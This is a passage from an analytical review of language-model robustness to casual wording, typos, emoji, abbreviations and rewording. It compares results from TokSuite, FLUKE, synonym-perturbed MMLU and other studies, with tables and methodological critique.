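One of the preprint's examples shows that the reward score can be a poor measure of correctness. Asked "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", the model Beaver-7B answered that the name means "true image", added some details, and scored 42.3. When the program replaced "of" with "that", the model gave the same meaning in a shorter answer, which scored 31.9. When the program misspelled the name as "vejonica", the model described a village in Serbia and scored 30.6. The reward model scored the shorter correct answer only 1.3 points above the one about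 a different subject. In another example, the score fell from 91.7 to 40.8 when a detailed list of five security measures became a brief one. Losing detail can make an answer less helpful without meaning that the model misunderstood the question.

The altered question can also affect the score directly, because the reward model reads it together with the answer. Some alterations change the question's meaning. At the highest level of word swapping, the Veronica question became "veronica the is meaning of what in english?", and Beaver-7B explained the word "what". That is a fair reading of the scrambled question, but it counts as a failure in the drop rate.

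The percentages also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Reward models learn from rankings, so adding 50 to every score would shrink every drop rate without changing which answers the models prefer. Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, both have an average drop rate of about 7.8 percent, but Alpaca-7B lost about 2.9 points and Llama-7B about 1.8. Whether the first stage of fine-tuning seems to have made the model less robust therefore depends on which measure is used.

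The evidence for the second stage has a selection problem. Beaver-7B, which adds reinforcement learning to Alpaca-7B, had the highest average drop rate of the seven models, 11.0 percent. But Wang and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions because Beaver-7B gave long answers to them. Some of those answers were probably long by chance and would have been shorter on a second attempt even without a perturbation. If the reward model favours length, as the examples suggest, this would exaggerate Beaver-7B's drop. In the Llama2 family, which was not used to choose the questions, the average drop rate rose only from 4.9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter base model to 5.4 percent for its chat version.

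Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having the judge score both answers against the canonical question, with no indication of which version of the question produced each answer. They can also test the judge by having it score the original answer against the altered question. If the score falls, the judge is reacting to the question, since the answer has not changed. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on transformed inputs and finds that they do react to rewording. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the performance loss on one set of difficult chat examples, so even the improved model would need this test.

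## Which perturbations hurt most across model families?

Of six perturbations that TokSuite (Altıntaş et al.) tested in English on the same fourteen models, rewriting the question as a web search does the most damage, though this result may partly reflect the format of the test. Abbreviations, emoji and repeated letters come next. The order of these three is uncertain because each score seems to come from only about 40 questions. Casual wording does somewhat less damage, and word reordering does little.

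### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

If one commercial model handles "sooo" better than another, the reason could be its tokenizer, training text, size or length of training. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained their own models and varied only the tokenizer. Each model uses the design of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B and has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting those in its token tables.

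The researchers took the tokenizers from existing systems, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-3, so the "families" in this comparison are tokenizer families. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens for ByT5, which works on single bytes, to about 256,000 for XGLM and Gemma-2. In the results below, each tokenizer's name refers to the small research model trained with it. The GPT-4o row, for example, describes a model that splits text as GPT-4o does, and is not evidence of how well OpenAI's own model answers.

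Two models can also differ because training starts from random values. To limit this, the researchers merged all the vocabularies into one list and gave each entry a single starting vector. If two tokenizers both have a token for "dog", their models start with the same vector for it.

Each model was then trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The English text came from web pages selected for their educational quality. These pages probably contain fewer stretched words and less slang than social media, so the models' training data may have included less casual writing than a typical commercial model's.

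The models were trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of text. ByT5, which uses a token for every byte, was trained on 100 gigabytes, while XGLM was trained on 477. Altıntaş and colleagues thought giving every model the same text would be worse, because some models would then train for more steps than others. When they retrained four models on identical text, the average drops across the main categories stayed between 0.23 and 0.25. Those categories do not include register and style, so the check provides little evidence about the five perturbations.

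### The questions

The 40 canonical English questions are short sentences to complete. Five ask for a capital city, and nine ask for a count, such as the number of days in a week or legs on a cow. Others ask for the chemical formula for water, the author of "Romeo and Juliet", or what bees produce. A few contain the answer, such as "Dr Smith is a doctor. Occupation of Dr Smith is", where the options are doctor, teacher, judge and lawyer.

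The answer options usually stay in their standard form, because the native speakers changed them only when they could not make the change in the question. This keeps the comparison simple, but it can also let a model answer correctly without understanding the altered word. In the flag version of the Japan question, only one of the four cities is a national capital today, so a model could pick it without knowing what the flag means. XGLM's tokenizer turns this flag into an "unknown" symbol, yet the model answers about 64 percent of all the emoji questions correctly. If it cannot read the other emoji either, most of its correct answers must come from the remaining words and the options.

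The benchmark also has smaller sets of mathematics and science questions. The R3 Research Team's *TokSuite Benchmark (STEM Collection)*, which describes the science set, defines its colloquial versions as rewrites in "more informal or descriptive language". A descriptive rewrite can replace a technical term with an explanation, which changes more than the register. It is unclear whether the English colloquial score includes these science questions.

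### The English results

The next table gives the relative accuracy drop for each kind of change (negative where accuracy rose), with canonical accuracy in English in the last column.

| Tokenizer | Search query | Abbreviation | Emoji | Letter repetition | Colloquial form | Word reordering | Character substitution | Canonical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
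| BLOOM | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| ByT5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.90 |
| Comma | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
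| Llama-3.2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| mBERT | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Tekken | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| TokenMonster | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.88 |
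| XGLM | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.26** | **0.24** | **0.21** | **0.16** | **0.07** | **−0.01** | **0.95** |

An average model gets about 95 of 100 canonical questions right. It gets about 88 right after word reordering, 80 in colloquial form, and between 70 and 75 with abbreviations, emoji or repeated letters. With search queries it gets about 59 right, compared with the 25 it would get by guessing.

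Of the five perturbations, word reordering causes the smallest drop for thirteen of the fourteen models, all but GPT-2, which did slightly better on colloquial questions. The most harmful perturbation varies more across models. Abbreviations cause the largest drop for six models, emoji for four and letter repetition for the other four. Search queries cause a larger drop than any of the five for eleven models.

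Models also differ most in how they handle letter repetition and emoji. The accuracy drop for repeated letters runs from 0.08 for XGLM to 0.36 for Qwen-3, and the drop for emoji runs from 0.11 for Aya to 0.33 for XGLM and Phi-3. XGLM therefore has the smallest drop for repeated letters but ties for the largest for emoji, a difference that a single "style" score would hide. The drops for abbreviations fall in a narrower range, from 0.18 to 0.32, and every model loses a substantial share of its accuracy.

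### Comparison with paraphrases, typos and styled text

As the last section explained, a score for casual wording needs to be compared with one for a neutral paraphrase. The benchmark's "equivalent expressions", which keep the meaning but change the sentence structure, roughly serve as that paraphrase. Their average drop in English is 0.08, so the 0.07 drop for word reordering is about what any rewording would cause. These results therefore don't suggest that unusual word order has an additional effect.

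Colloquial wording causes twice as large a drop as equivalent expressions, and the drop is larger for eleven of the fourteen models. About half of the colloquial drop may therefore come from new wording in general. The comparison is loose because the two sets may alter different questions or different amounts of text. The gap also varies by language. In Chinese, the drops are 0.16 for colloquial wording and 0.03 for equivalent expressions, while in Turkish they are 0.13 and 0.11.

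English typos cause an average drop of 0.15, about the same as colloquial wording and less than abbreviations, emoji or repeated letters. Grammatical mistakes cause a drop of only 0.04. A single typo can still make many models fail if it produces another real word. Six of the fourteen models answer incorrectly when "week" is misspelled as "weak" in the question about the number of days in a week, while three fail on "Turkey's capital turns out to be".

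Unicode styling, which replaces ordinary letters with characters that look circled, raised or handwritten, hurts much more than any of the style changes. Its average drop is 0.53, and most of the models lose more than half of their accuracy. People can read most of these characters at a glance, but many tokenizers have no familiar token for a word written in them.

### Does a search query still work as a sentence to complete?

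The search-query result is the largest in the category and also the hardest to interpret. Altıntaş and colleagues describe these items as shortened keyword expressions. The Japan question, for example, might become "capital japan".

The canonical version ends in "is", so the next words should be the answer. A web page could continue "capital japan" in many ways, perhaps with another keyword such as "map" or "population", so a base model assigns a lower probability to all four cities. The differences between these probabilities may shrink until a city's general frequency or the length of its name determines the result.

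The drop of 0.38 could therefore have two causes. The model may have trouble recovering the question from the keywords, or it may recover the question but not treat it as a request. A chat system has less of the second problem, since it is trained to answer users and so tends to treat a short message as a request. The drops in Turkish (0.32) and Italian (0.40) are similar to the English one, but they don't distinguish between the two causes, because both would apply in every language.

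Researchers could separate the two by ending both versions with the same cue, such as "Answer:". If most of the drop disappeared, the missing verb would be the main cause. Until someone tests this, the result is best read as a weakness of base models in this format, and only as weak evidence that a search-style message would confuse an assistant.

The format matters less for the five named perturbations. "Of Japan the capital is" and "The capitallll of Japan is" can both still be completed with an answer. An abbreviation or emoji would cause a similar problem only if it ended the sentence or replaced the verb.

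### How many questions are behind each score?

Altıntaş and colleagues report the number of examples only by language or subject. The R3 Research Team lists the small number of questions for each perturbation among the limitations of the science set. But readers can estimate the totals for the English changes from the scores. Llama-3.2 answered every canonical English question correctly, so its drop equals its share of wrong answers. Its drop of 0.10 for word reordering would be 4 wrong answers out of 40, and the other thirteen scores in that column also fit a total of 40.

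The same arithmetic gives 37 questions each for search queries and abbreviations, 41 for letter repetition, 44 for emoji and only 16 for character substitution. Totals twice as large would also fit the scores, but they are less likely because the average English change has only about 28 examples. No total near 40 fits the colloquial scores, which probably come from a larger set.

With 40 questions, each answer is worth 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The gap between abbreviations and letter repetition is about 5 points, so two badly chosen abbreviations could account for it. Averaging over fourteen models does not fix this, because they all answered the same questions and many of them are likely to misread an unclear question. For the same reason, the agreement on word reordering is weaker evidence than it looks. But the 29-point gap between reordering and search queries is much too large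 to depend on a few questions.

Differences between individual models are even less certain. The widest gap for letter repetition is between XGLM, with about 36 correct answers out of 41, and Qwen-3, with about 25. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if XGLM got every question right that Qwen-3 did, plus eleven more. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 11 to 0 would happen about once in 1,000 comparisons. But with 91 pairs of models, the chance of finding at least one gap this large is up to 9 percent.

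Some of the differences are probably real, since the models vary a little more than sampling alone would suggest. A plausible explanation for the emoji differences is that Aya, the best model, has a single token for the Japanese flag, which XGLM cannot read. But another set of 40 questions could reorder most of the middle of the table. The published significance tests and repeated training runs do not cover register and style. The main results table also omits the category, so scores for the five perturbations appear only in an appendix, each from a single training run.

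The small sets also explain an odd result for character substitution, which the paper lists beside emoji without giving an example. mBERT has a drop of −0.08, meaning that its accuracy rose. It answered 37 of the 40 canonical questions correctly and every altered question correctly. But if the altered versions cover only 16 questions, the three it missed may not be among them. In that case, the drop partly measures which questions the native speakers chose to alter. The average drop of −0.01 shows that character substitution did little harm, but it doesn't show that the change helped.

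This mismatch can affect the other perturbations too, though probably less, because 37 to 44 altered versions could cover most of the original questions. A cleaner comparison would recalculate canonical accuracy for each perturbation, using only the questions it alters.

### A low drop can go with low accuracy

TokenMonster has the lowest average drop in the register and style category, 0.11, compared with 0.19 for all the models. Altıntaş and colleagues also find it the most robust model in their main comparison, which is surprising because its tokenizer has only 32,000 tokens and was built from English text alone. They acknowledge that this robustness comes with lower canonical performance. TokenMonster answers 88 percent of the canonical English questions correctly, the lowest of the fourteen models, and its average over all languages and subjects is also the lowest, at 0.76 compared with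 0.84.

A user probably cares more about whether an answer is right than about how far a model's score drops from its own baseline. Reordering questions causes a smaller drop for TokenMonster (0.06) than for Llama-3.2 (0.10), but Llama-3.2 started higher and still answers about 36 of 40 correctly, compared with 33 for TokenMonster. With abbreviations, TokenMonster answers about 22 of 37 correctly, fewer than any other model. BLOOM, GPT-2, GPT-4o and Phi-3 each answer about 28 correctly.

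Its lead in the category also comes mostly from languages other than English. Its drops on the five English perturbations average 0.19, the same as the average for all fourteen models. Its drop on colloquial questions is zero in Farsi and Turkish and 0.04 in Chinese. These small drops could reflect a real advantage, but they could also be partly luck, because a model that misses more canonical questions has more wrong answers that might turn into right ones.

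### Results in other languages

The benchmark tests only some of the changes outside English. Emoji, letter repetition and character substitution have no published scores for the other languages.

| Perturbation | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Abbreviation | 0.26 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Colloquial form | 0.16 | – | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
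| Word reordering | 0.07 | – | 0.13 | – | – |

Colloquial wording lowers scores by a similar amount in four quite different languages, so the English result is less likely to depend on a few odd phrases. Abbreviations have a less consistent effect. The Italian drop is less than half the English one, and drops for individual models range from −0.03 for Qwen-3 to 0.28 for Gemma-2. Native speakers wrote the abbreviations for each language separately, so the Italian ones may just be more common or easier to recognise. Word reordering lowers scores nearly twice as much in Turkish as in English, but a gap this small could come from two or three questions.

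These drops are hard to convert back into numbers of correct answers, because the published canonical accuracies for Italian, Turkish and Chinese appear to be under the wrong headings. The paper gives Aya an accuracy of 0.97 in Chinese and a drop of −0.14 when invisible characters are added to the Chinese questions, which would mean that Aya answered about 111 percent of the altered questions correctly. The text also describes the models as strong in Italian and weaker in Chinese, but the table shows the opposite. The English figures do not have this problem.

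### Models trained by industry

Altıntaş and colleagues also ran the benchmark on the actual Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and their relatives, 25 in all. They tested five of these only in English because those models had little training in other languages. The largest models have 30 billion parameters or more. The 25 models were trained for much longer than the research models. Gemma-2-2B, for example, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many.

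None of the published tables for these models includes register and style, so it is unknown how the models handle abbreviations, emoji or repeated letters on this benchmark. Other categories give some indirect evidence, and the next table uses them to compare each research model with an industry-trained model from the same family as its tokenizer. All scores are for English, and "word forms" covers contractions, compounds and inflections.

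| Tokenizer | Industry-trained model | Noise: research model | Noise: industry model | Word forms: research model | Word forms: industry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aya | Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The industry-trained models are much more robust to noise, but three of the four are no more robust to changed word forms. Contractions are probably the main reason, since they cause by far the largest drop in that category, an average of 0.28 in the research models. The test format may be at fault again, so this result is weak evidence that longer training does not help with informal style, even though contractions are common in casual writing. The paper's example changes "Google is" to "Google's", and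 one canonical question asks the model to complete 'In "I work at Google", Google is' with "company". After the contraction, "Google's company" reads as a company that belongs to Google. This wording would still mislead a better model, and might mislead it more.

The averages across all the reported categories also fell by 0.05 to 0.10, from 0.26 for each of the four research models to between 0.16 and 0.21 for their industry counterparts with the same tokenizer family. This drop is similar to the gap of 0.10 across all the research models, whose averages run from 0.17 for the most robust tokenizer to 0.27 for the least. It is therefore hard to accept, for these models, the argument by Altıntaş and colleagues that tokenizer design is the dominant influence on robustness and that improvements like these are modest. They also warn that the research and industry models differ in data, design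 and size, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

The missing scores for register and style should be fairly easy to obtain. The questions are public, and Altıntaş and colleagues have added them to the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program that can run them on other models.

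## Do other tasks and stronger models show the same weaknesses?

Stronger models also change their answers when a question is reworded casually, but how often depends a lot on the task. The scores in the last section came from models of about a billion parameters completing short factual sentences. On the FLUKE tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 gets only one of the original and casual versions right for 14 percent of pronoun questions and 4 percent of school math problems. Rewording in general seems to cause much of this, because turning active sentences into passive ones changes about as many answers as casual wording does.

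### Casual wording on six tasks

Otmakhova and colleagues tested five large models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer directly, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four of the six tasks, the researchers also tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three small older models they had trained for each task. The table shows U, the percentage of pairs on which a model gets only one version right, averaged over the models tested. The last two columns are for GPT-5 alone.

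| Task | Casual style | Singlish | Spelling errors | Active to passive | GPT-5: casual style | GPT-5: Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a pronoun refers to | 15.8 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 26.2 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Following instructions | 11.0 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Finding names in a sentence | 8.8 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Spotting contradictions in a dialogue | 7.2 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
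| Judging film reviews | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| School mathematics | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Each test has about 100 items, so one item is worth about one point. GPT-5's scores of 4.0 for casual mathematics problems and 1.0 for misspelled ones differ by about three problems, which could easily be due to chance. The pattern across tasks is more convincing, since casual style has a higher average than spelling errors on all six tasks.

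However, some of the published figures need correcting. For BERT, GPT-2 and T5, the paper reports identical name-finding scores and confidence intervals for casual style and for changes in text length, so one set is probably a copying error. The five large models alone average 6.6 for casual style and 6.4 for spelling on this task, which is no real difference. GPT-5's score for casual instructions is 9.0 in one table and 7.0 in another.

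The paper's overall averages also exaggerate the gap between casual style and spelling. For the five large models, they work out at 9.1 for casual style and 2.2 for spelling, or about four times as many changes for casual style. The published numbers fit only if the style average covers pronouns, names, mathematics and instructions, while the spelling average covers film reviews, dialogues and mathematics, where models are generally more stable. Over all six tasks, the same models average 7.5 for casual style and 3.9 for spelling, so casual wording causes about twice as many changes.

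Mathematics problems are probably stable because the numbers and the relations between them usually survive a rewrite. One Singlish version ends with "Lynn run how many miles?", but every distance in the problem is unchanged. A pronoun question can depend on a much smaller clue. In "The sniper shot the terrorist because he was a bad guy", the reader has to work out from "bad guy" that "he" is the terrorist, and a casual rewrite can easily make such a clue weaker or stronger. The pronoun also has only two candidates, so a model that guessed on both versions would have an expected U of 50 percent.

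Another reason instruction-following tasks are sensitive is that a reply must meet every requirement to count as correct, so a small difference between two long replies can change the mark. Otmakhova and colleagues also found that models confused instructions about capital letters with the capitals used in the instructions themselves.

The pronoun results may partly come from a few difficult items. All eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, score between 12 and 19 on the casual versions, but their Singlish scores range from 2.9 to 26.9. If the same dozen casual sentences account for most of the changes, unclear rewriting could be the cause. Otmakhova and colleagues have published a dashboard of the models' outputs, so other researchers could check this.

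### Is casualness the cause?

Changing a sentence from active to passive voice rewords it without making it casual, so it serves as a rough baseline. Averaged over all six tasks, the five large models have a U of 8.3 for passive sentences and 7.5 for casual ones. Pronoun questions raise the passive score because the passive voice changes where the two people appear in the sentence. Without that task, the averages are 6.0 for passive sentences and 6.1 for casual ones, so these results don't suggest that casual wording does any extra harm.

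This differs from the English results of Altıntaş and colleagues, where colloquial questions caused twice as large a drop as neutral rewordings. The difference may arise because their small research models were trained on less casual text and because the FLUKE rewrites are fairly mild. A passive sentence is also an imperfect baseline, because it often sounds more formal than the original.

Politeness, another part of register, does not reliably help. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tests seven models on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions with polite, toxic or random changes to the wording. Polite wording lowered accuracy by a relative 2.23 percent for GPT-5-nano and 14.15 percent for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Six of the seven models lost more accuracy with random changes than with mildly toxic ones, which again suggests that extra or different words can lower accuracy whatever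 their tone. Tone may still matter at the extreme, since four models lost more accuracy as the wording became more toxic.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

A larger study finds that changing words hurts performance more than changing sentence structure. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions; SQuAD, which has questions to be answered from Wikipedia passages; and AMEGA, which has open clinical questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced two altered versions of each benchmark. In one, it replaced words with synonyms. In the other, it made grammatical changes, such as active to passive, in sentences that a program had identified as suitable.

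| Benchmark | Measure | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | F1, which gives partial credit, in points out of 100 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Adherence to clinical guidelines, in points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Changing sentence structure had a small effect on MMLU, which fits the earlier result for word reordering. One question changed from "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" to "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?", which is close to the reordering that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. But questions with no suitable sentence to restructure may have stayed the same, which would shrink the average effect.

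The large drop for synonyms on MMLU is harder to interpret because the rewriting also changed the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". A wrong option, "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, became "Anticipation-benefit". These terms changed even though the rewriting prompt asked for technical terms to be kept. Kostić and colleagues do not report testing the altered questions on people, so some of the lost accuracy may come from options that an expert would not recognise either.

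The scores give this explanation some support. Eleven of the models answer more than 75 percent of the original MMLU questions correctly, and all of them lose between 8.3 and 9.7 points. They come from five developers and differ widely in size, so one might expect their sensitivity to wording to vary more. The loss would be this uniform if the synonyms spoiled a fixed share of the questions, but also if the models all relied on standard terms. Only a test with human experts could distinguish these explanations.

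SQuAD is a useful comparison because the rewriting had to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged. Synonyms lowered performance on SQuAD by only 0.66 points more than structural changes did. Part of the difference from MMLU may come from the task, since copying an answer from a text requires less knowledge of technical terms. Even so, the MMLU result is only weak evidence that synonyms are a serious problem when the key terms are kept.

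Kostić and colleagues also find that rewording hardly changes how models rank on MMLU. With synonyms, the correlation between the original and altered rankings is 0.98, where 1 means the same order. It is 0.93 for SQuAD, where GPT-4.1-Nano falls from eighth to twelfth place, and 0.89 for AMEGA. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores should therefore be cautious, but a clear lead on MMLU would probably remain after rewording.

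### Evidence that models can read damaged text

Other studies conclude that language models are robust, but most of them tested models on misspelled text. *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) reports that generative models cope well with several levels of noise, unlike BERT and RoBERTa. A revision in October 2025 added results for GPT-4 and LLaMa-3. The paper also reports that generative models set a new record at correcting grammatical errors with little prompting, so at least some models can recognise an error and work out what the writer meant.

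*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (ICML 2026) tests much heavier perturbations by adding many typos, shuffling the letters of nearly every word, or inserting more invisible characters than there are visible ones. Many models still perform well on text that people can hardly read. *Word Form Matters* (2025) likewise finds that models recover almost the full meaning of lightly scrambled words.

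Some models tolerate invisible characters much better than others. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, which seems to be an earlier version of the ICML paper, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) insert one or more of these characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark, so that the model receives a familiar word as separate letters with meaningless tokens between them. With one character inserted each time, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on school mathematics falls from 94.4 to 88.5 percent, and with three it falls to 70.6 percent. Qwen3-30B falls from 95.6 to 57.5 percent with one and to 2.2 percent with three, and the Llama models perform very poorly.

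These findings conflict less with the others than the words "robust" and "sensitive" suggest, partly because the researchers reasonably judge losses against different expectations. Zhuo and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Reasoner's loss of 5.9 points as slight because they expected text in this condition to be nearly unusable, while Kostić and colleagues call an average loss of 7.72 points substantial because they expected synonyms to make no difference.

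The studies also test different abilities. A model that reads "porblem" has to recover a familiar word and can use the rest of the sentence to do it. A synonym or a casual rewrite leaves every word readable but may suggest a slightly different question. The higher FLUKE scores for casual style than for spelling suggest that a model can be good at the first task and less reliable at the second. That comparison is not quite fair either, because a casual rewrite can change the whole sentence, while a spelling error changes only a letter or two.

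*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by applying keyboard slips, swapped letters and fillers such as "um" and "you know" at the same four rates, from 5 to 30 percent of the words. The fillers make a question sound more conversational but leave every original word intact, so the effects of a chatty tone can be separated from those of misspelling.

Letter repetition is the closest of the five named perturbations to these spelling tests. A model that can solve a problem with a meaningless character after every letter should have little trouble with "sooo". The results are much weaker evidence of how models handle abbreviations and emoji substitution, which remove most or all of the original word.

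### Do larger models do better?

Larger models are usually more robust, partly because they are better at the task itself. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics. For casual style, U was 16 with 8 billion parameters, 6 with 70 billion and 6 with 405 billion. For spelling errors, it was 10, 2 and 2. They conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. The negation scores of 22, 17 and 18 fit this claim, but the casual style scores do not fit it well, because they improved by more points than the spelling scores did.

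Altıntaş and colleagues found a much smaller effect of model size. Their models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average relative drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The two studies hardly contradict each other, because their ranges of model size don't overlap. The drops are also averaged over many kinds of change, so they don't show how size affects a model's sensitivity to casual wording in particular.

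The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference too. Altıntaş and colleagues used questions that most of their models could already answer, so a larger model had little room to benefit from knowing more. Mathematics problems leave more room. On GSM8K, the source of the FLUKE problems, Zhuo and colleagues measured accuracies of 82.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 93.6 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. If each model's success on one version of a problem were independent of its success on the other, U would be about 28 percent for the smaller model and 12 percent for the larger. The measured values of 16 and 6 percent are lower, but their ratio is similar. The larger model may therefore be more consistent mainly because it is better at mathematics.

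Kostić and colleagues report the opposite effect of size on MMLU. Model size correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy lost to synonyms, which they take to mean that larger models are less robust on this benchmark. But small models start close to chance and have little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, answers 25.7 percent of the original questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options, and loses 0.9 points. The next table corrects for guessing as in the earlier section on scoring, by dividing each model's loss by the part of its accuracy above 25 percent.

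| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 0.16 |

Within these two families, the larger models now look slightly more robust. The Gemma models show no clear trend on the same scale, with losses of 0.18, 0.19 and 0.18 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The MMLU results therefore give little reason to think size makes a model more fragile. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the correlations for synonyms were negative (−0.47 and −0.67), so larger models lost less even before any correction.

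Model size matters most when words break into unfamiliar tokens. Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3 models mathematics problems with every character as a separate token and no added noise. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 59 percent of its accuracy, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 31 percent. Models with 4 billion parameters or more lost between 3 and 7 percent. This is a reason for caution about the results of Altıntaş and colleagues, whose main models are in the size range that did badly here. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved only a little, though, so longer training may matter as much as size.

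### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models do better on some tasks and worse on others. In mathematics, GPT-5's U averages 1.6 across all kinds of change and DeepSeek R1's averages 2.0, compared with 2.7 to 5.5 for the three models that answer directly. GPT-5 is also the most consistent on pronouns, with an average U of 7.7. When a pronoun question changes from active to passive, GPT-5's U is 9.5, compared with 26.3 for GPT-4o and 30.5 for Llama 3.1.

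The advantage is much smaller for casual style. On mathematics, the two reasoning models score 4 and 3, and the other three score 4, 3 and 6. On pronouns, GPT-5 scores 14, the same as Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Reasoning may help a model reconstruct who did what in a rearranged sentence but do little when the clues themselves have changed, though a few items could also account for this.

The two reasoning models do worst at finding names. DeepSeek R1 averages 13.0 and GPT-5 9.3 over all the changes, compared with 6.4 to 7.5 for the other three models. But the researchers ran the reasoning models at temperature 1, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, and the others at 0. They report no baseline from repeated runs of the original questions.

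Randomness could well explain much of this gap. DeepSeek R1 scores at least 8.2 for all 17 kinds of change, and GPT-5 at least 6.3, even for changes that hardly affect the other models. Repeated sampling would produce high scores like these that barely depend on the change. The same randomness does little harm in mathematics, where both models are almost perfectly consistent on misspelled problems, perhaps because a math problem has one right answer, while exactly where a name starts and ends is often debatable.

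Warning a reasoning model about the change does not reliably help. With a note in the prompt that the text had been made casual, GPT-5's U fell by 3 points on pronouns, rose by 6 on instructions, and changed by no more than 1 on the other four tasks.

### Compressed models, emoji and letter repetition

Quantization, which stores each number in a model with fewer bits, does not seem to make models much more sensitive to informal typing. Ayadi and colleagues tested LLaMA models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with free answers, after applying fifteen perturbations that included added emoji and repeated letters. They report that the 4-bit models stayed close in accuracy to the 16-bit versions. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger 4-bit model was generally better than a smaller 16-bit one.

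These results are little help in judging emoji or letter repetition separately. The researchers plot each perturbation for LLaMA-3-8B but don't give the numbers, and their conclusions are about all fifteen together. The emoji are also added to the text rather than substituted for parts of it.

The full models' combined scores fell further with more changes to each question. With four changes, LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy fell from 69 to 52 percent, and with sixteen it fell to 28 percent. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 34 to 19 and then to 8 percent. In relative terms, four changes reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 43 percent and the larger model's by 25 percent. TriviaQA has no answer options, so guessing cannot hide the smaller model's losses as it does on MMLU.

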